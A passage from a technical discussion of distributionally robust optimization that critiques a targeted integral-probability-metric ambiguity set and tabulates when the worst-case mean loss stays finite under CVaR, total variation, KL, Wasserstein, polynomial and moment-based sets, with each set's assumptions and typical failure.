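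Using the set to protect against a shift is nearly circular, because the set covers exactly those distributions, subject to the bound Ω, under which no decision's mean loss rises by more than r. A user worried about a new failure that would raise the mean loss by 10 must choose r = 10, and the set does not help them judge whether such a failure is plausible.

The table compares these replacements with the standard balls. The finiteness conditions concern the worst-case mean of a non-negative loss.

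| Ambiguity set | Worst case is finite if | Assumption about unseen distributions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR set | the nominal mean is finite | no case becomes more than 1/α times as likely | a new kind of case appears |
| Total variation, loss capped at B | always | at most r of the probability moves, and losses above B are impossible or ignored | the choice of B determines the answer |
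| Total variation with a moment bound | E[Lᵖ] ≤ M throughout the set, for some p > 1 | the same M holds in use | M is too small, and no sample reveals it |
| KL ball | the nominal loss has a finite exponential moment | the KL divergence is at most r | lognormal and power-law losses give an infinite worst case |
| Polynomial ball, degree k | the nominal moment of order k/(k − 1) is finite | the tail is only moderately heavier | the analyst misjudges the nominal tail |
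| Deo's extrapolated model | the fitted tail index is above 1 | the tail is no heavier than the fitted one | the fitted tail is too light |
| Fixed mean and moment of order p | always | the stated moments are correct | more data do not narrow the set |
| Wasserstein ball, order p | the nominal mean is finite and the loss grows no faster than distance to the power p | probability moves only a short distance on average | a few examples move very far |
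| Targeted integral probability metric | always | no decision's mean loss rises by more than r, and the second moment is at most Ω | a shift raises losses by more than r |
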